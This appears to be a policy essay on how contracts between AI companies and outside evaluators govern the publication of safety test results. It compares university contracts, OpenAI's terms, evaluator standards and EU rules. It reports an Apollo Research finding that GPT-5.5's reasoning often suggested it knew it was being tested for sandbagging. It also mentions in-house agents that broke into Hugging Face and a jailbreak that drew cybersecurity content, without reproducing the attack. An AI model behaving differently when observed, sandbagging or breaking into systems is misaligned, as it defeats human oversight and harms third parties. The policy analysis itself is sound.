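A test of GPT-5.5 shows how much can depend on text that ordinary users do not see. Apollo Research, an evaluator, tested whether the model would sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on a test, by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 still scored between 99.6% and 100%. But Apollo read the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem. In 52% of the samples, the traces showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected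 its alignment was being tested. The figure was 0% in comparison versions of the task.

The scores alone are reassuring, but the traces raise the possibility that the model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

Suppose a researcher makes a similar finding about another unreleased model. She tests a saved version of it in May and finishes her report on 1 June. The company plans to release the model on 1 August.

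In the first case, her university's contract uses Ohio State's template. She sends the company her paper on 1 June, and it has until 1 July to respond. It can delete the model's name, the launch date and any technical details it gave her in confidence. It might also claim the reasoning traces as its confidential information, even if it never marked them, because the template covers information that she should reasonably have known was confidential. She could answer that the traces are results because the model wrote them in response to her tests. At worst, she would probably lose the quotations. She could still publish the percentage of traces that mention a test, because that is her own count.

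If the company also found an invention in the paper, it could delay publication until 30 August at the latest. Otherwise, she can report in July, before the launch, that an unreleased model often seemed to detect when someone was testing it.

If she had signed OpenAI's published terms instead, everything the model wrote and everything she learned by using it would be confidential on 1 June. She would need written approval to publish, and the excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to decide.

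The release on 1 August helps her only if OpenAI releases the snapshot she tested. OpenAI defines non-public models to include unreleased "versions and snapshots", so if the company trains the model a little more in July, her snapshot never becomes public and her results stay confidential. Evaluators may not know whether this has happened. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, recommends that auditors test a version extremely similar to the released one, but acknowledges that the similarity is hard to verify.

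Even if the snapshots match, she has to submit the report for approval. The stricter confidentiality excerpt also covers any information about OpenAI's technology that she obtained through the work. This could include reasoning traces that OpenAI shows only to selected evaluators, even after the launch.

She could instead repeat the tests from an ordinary account in August and publish the results without approval. If the model behaved as before, she would again find near-perfect scores. But she could not repeat the count, because she would not have access to the private reasoning text. She would therefore still need the company's approval to publish the worrying half of her finding, though not the reassuring half.

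In practice, OpenAI has been more generous than these terms require. Apollo's 52% became public, and OpenAI cited it as the kind of evidence that helps readers interpret a score. Lucas Sato of METR has listed what METR removed from its public report on GPT-5: some longer extracts from reasoning traces, details of the assurances OpenAI had given, and some context about an interim report. He says the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. A university contract might have produced much the same report, with quotations shortened and findings intact. But a university researcher could have insisted on that outcome, while METR and Apollo needed OpenAI's permission.

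### University contracts with AI companies

When an AI company pays a university for research, the university's ordinary publication policy applies. Berkeley's open research commons, where AI companies work with university researchers, is subject to the University of California rule against giving a sponsor the final decision on what to publish. MIT, which runs an AI laboratory jointly with IBM, refuses restrictive clauses except in rare cases. These policies are good reasons to expect ordinary publication terms, but they do not prove what any contract contains, as Betty Dong's case showed.

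Some programs, such as OpenAI's NextGenAI, which began in 2025, give universities both research grants and free use of a company's models. A research office can negotiate the terms of a grant, but a professor who tests an unreleased model may also have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. If that agreement requires the company's approval before publication, the company can block her paper even if the grant contract protects her freedom to publish.

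A university could hardly sign OpenAI's published testing terms unchanged. University of California staff would have to refuse the approval right in those terms or seek an exception. Stanford's ban on secret research would also be an obstacle if OpenAI let only two named people use an unreleased model, because the rest of the laboratory could not take part in the main work. In the United States, the approval right could also remove the results' exclusion from export controls.

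This may be one reason organizations such as METR and Apollo do so much of the testing before release. They can sign quickly and accept terms that a university's contract office would reject. The public gets tests that might not otherwise happen, but the evaluators have less contractual protection than a professor would.

### The case for stricter terms

AI companies have some reasons to control publication that seldom arise in a university laboratory. The most serious is that a report could help someone do harm. For example, an evaluator may have found a reliable way to make a model give instructions for a weapon, and publishing the method would make it available to everyone.

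Evaluators generally accept some limits on what they publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, makes openness the default but advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions and methods of attack. It also advises them to keep part of each test set private, because companies may otherwise train later models on the answers. The guidance distinguishes the public from governments and developers, who may need the full details to fix a problem.

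Under this advice, the evaluator decides what to withhold and can still report that an attack worked. The OpenAI playbook itself reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a single attack that drew prohibited cybersecurity content from GPT-5.5 for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, but it does not include the attack.

A company may need time to fix a flaw before anyone mentions it, since even a vague report shows attackers where to look. A fixed deadline provides that time unless the fix takes longer than expected. OpenAI also finds flaws in other organizations' products, and its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows it to disclose them even if timelines shift or the two sides disagree about severity. An evaluator bound by the terms in OpenAI's published excerpts could not do the same with a flaw in OpenAI's own model.

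Trade secrets are a harder problem in AI access agreements than in most sponsored research. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an evaluator can work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. An evaluator who tests models for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. One who works in a company's offices may overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment.

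Control over publication does little to prevent most of this, because the evaluator already knows the secret. A company can do more by supplying its own laptops, restricting what leaves the building and requiring evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Evaluators can take precautions too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

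Companies still need to redact secrets that would otherwise appear in the report. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would let a company redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. This is much narrower than a right to redact anything non-public. Its weak point is the term "commercially sensitive", which could cover a finding that a company's monitoring often fails, because the company could lose customers over it. The term would be safer if it covered only information that a competitor could use to build or improve a product.

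Launch dates are easier to protect because they only need to stay secret until the company announces the model. Before then, a company can reasonably object to an evaluator revealing it. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors commit to publishing their results at launch.

But release cannot be the only end date. Companies use some models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release a version without safeguards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. If confidentiality lasted until release, a company could keep the most worrying results private by not releasing the model. A better term would end the review at release or after a fixed number of days, whichever came first, and let the company remove the model's name if it was still secret.

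A launch deadline can also be too early for the evaluator. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. An evaluator in that position might prefer to publish a short statement at launch and a full report weeks later.

Companies can also point out that they are doing the evaluator a favor. A drug company needs a hospital to run its trial, but an AI company can usually release a model without METR. METR relies on donations, and companies give it free access to their models. A company that volunteers for testing also risks bad publicity that a rival avoids by refusing to take part. Testing can create legal risks as well. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

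They suggest that a company might be more willing to take part if it could withdraw before publication, but they recognize that the worst findings might then go unpublished.

Free access arguably strengthens the case for a right to publish, because an evaluator who dislikes a company's terms cannot get its unreleased models from anyone else. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) conclude that evaluators who are given access must also have control over publication, among other things. They draw on earlier work showing that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure can feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when no one censors them.

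The Frontier Risk Report also provides some evidence that companies will take part without a veto, since four did so. They may have agreed partly because each could leave beforehand, and a company might be more wary of a report on itself alone.

The danger of misuse is therefore a good reason to withhold particular details, and trade secrets are a good reason for narrow redaction, but neither requires a company to approve the conclusions. Free access explains why companies can obtain strict terms, but it is little reason to think those terms are right.

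### Standards from evaluators and industry

Evaluators have tried to improve their bargaining position by agreeing on the terms they will accept. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, sets minimum conditions for an independent assessment in its AEF-1 standard. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, the evaluator needs enough access, computing power and time, and must be free to decide the assessment's scope and methods and how to present the results.

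SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, helped develop the standard and has published how it applies it. It shows each report to the AI company before publication, and the company can identify confidential business information for removal. The company may not redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio controls the analysis and the wording, and tells readers if a redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also withholds dangerous biological information, using a set list of topics and advice from academics, civil society and governments.

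When public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so nobody has to rely on the company's summary. An evaluator whose work appears only in a system card cannot correct misleading emphasis there.

These practices meet most of the university standard. SecureBio makes the final decision, and its results are not the company's confidential information. It withholds some material because of the risk of misuse, a ground that universities do not normally list, but it makes that judgment itself. The practices do not limit the company's review to a set number of days. A company that took two months to identify its confidential information could delay a report on a model that millions of people were already using.

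An evaluator's principles also cannot override a contract it has signed. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, but has not said whether it accepted the approval clause in OpenAI's published excerpts. If it did, it would need OpenAI's cooperation to follow its own rule against hiding unfavorable findings. AEF-1 will protect evaluators better if companies write it into their contracts, or if enough evaluators refuse to work without it. The Toronto hospitals similarly refused to work with drug companies that did not accept their new rules, and only two negotiations failed as a result.

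The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own trade body, leaves more to the developer's discretion. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to internal testing, and says developers may use them where appropriate, at the times and depths they think most useful. The report lists independence of judgment among the characteristics of an effective assessment, but it does not prescribe standards. It describes what member companies do or are considering, and notes that their aims and approaches often differ.

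The Frontier Model Forum reasonably points out that an outsider repeating a company's test may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and sometimes infrastructure that the company cannot share securely. Requiring evaluators to publish everything needed to repeat their work would prevent some useful assessments.

The two approaches also suit different purposes. If an assessment mainly helps a company decide whether to release a model, a confidential report may be enough, as when a firm pays an engineer to inspect its factory. But if the company then publicly cites the assessment as evidence that the model is safe, readers need to know what the evaluator concluded and what the company could remove from the report.

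*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a middle course in which an oversight body receives every full report, including the confidential parts. The company could not suppress material findings. The public would get a formal statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. If the company and the evaluator disagreed about access to information, a neutral arbitrator would decide. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would gain nothing by withholding evidence.

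This would enforce safety rules better than voluntary agreements, because a regulator who reads the full report can act on it. But the evaluator would have less freedom to publish than a university researcher. Other scientists could not examine the evidence, and the public would depend on the oversight body to notice a weak assessment. Charnock and colleagues would give the public more information, through detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redactions and editorial control for the evaluator.

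Governments are starting to make audits compulsory. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An evaluator doing a required audit has a stronger position than one the company lets in voluntarily, because the company needs an auditor and cannot simply end the arrangement. But the company may still choose its auditor, so auditors that insist on publishing could lose work to others that do not.

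### European rules on access and publication

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and calls for companies to have qualified independent evaluators test them. For testing before release, the chapter covers access in more detail than publication. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues criticize this word because the code does not define what it means in practice. The company reports on external evaluations to the regulator, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the public sees high-level summaries at most. A company could follow these provisions and still require evaluators to get its approval before publishing their own papers.

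The code's terms are more generous once a model is on the market. Companies should then give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning traces where available. They also promise not to retaliate against them for publishing, as long as the evaluators follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would increase the risk.

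This would change the outcome for the researcher who tested the unreleased model. If she qualified for the access, she could repeat her count of the reasoning traces after 1 August and normally publish the result about six weeks after telling the company. Thirty business days is close to the review periods in university contracts, which suggests that AI companies can work with a fixed limit. She would still have to wait for the launch, and the code would not bind a company that had not signed it.

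The Digital Services Act goes further, though for a different kind of company. It lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A regulator approves the researchers, so the platform cannot choose only those it likes. The researchers must show that the data and time frame they request are necessary and proportionate. The platform may ask for changes if a request would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must propose another way to meet the researchers' needs.

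To get the data, researchers must also commit to making their results public, free of charge, within a reasonable period after finishing the work, while respecting users' rights. "Reasonable" is vaguer than a fixed number of days, but it limits how long the researcher can delay and gives the platform no power to approve the paper.

The law does not cover an AI company's unreleased models or the records of its internal agents, which can be more dangerous to disclose than most platform data. But it allows for secure "data vaults", where researchers can analyze sensitive records under limits on copying and keeping them. An AI company could protect reasoning traces and incident logs in the same way, and a regulator could decide which researchers get access.
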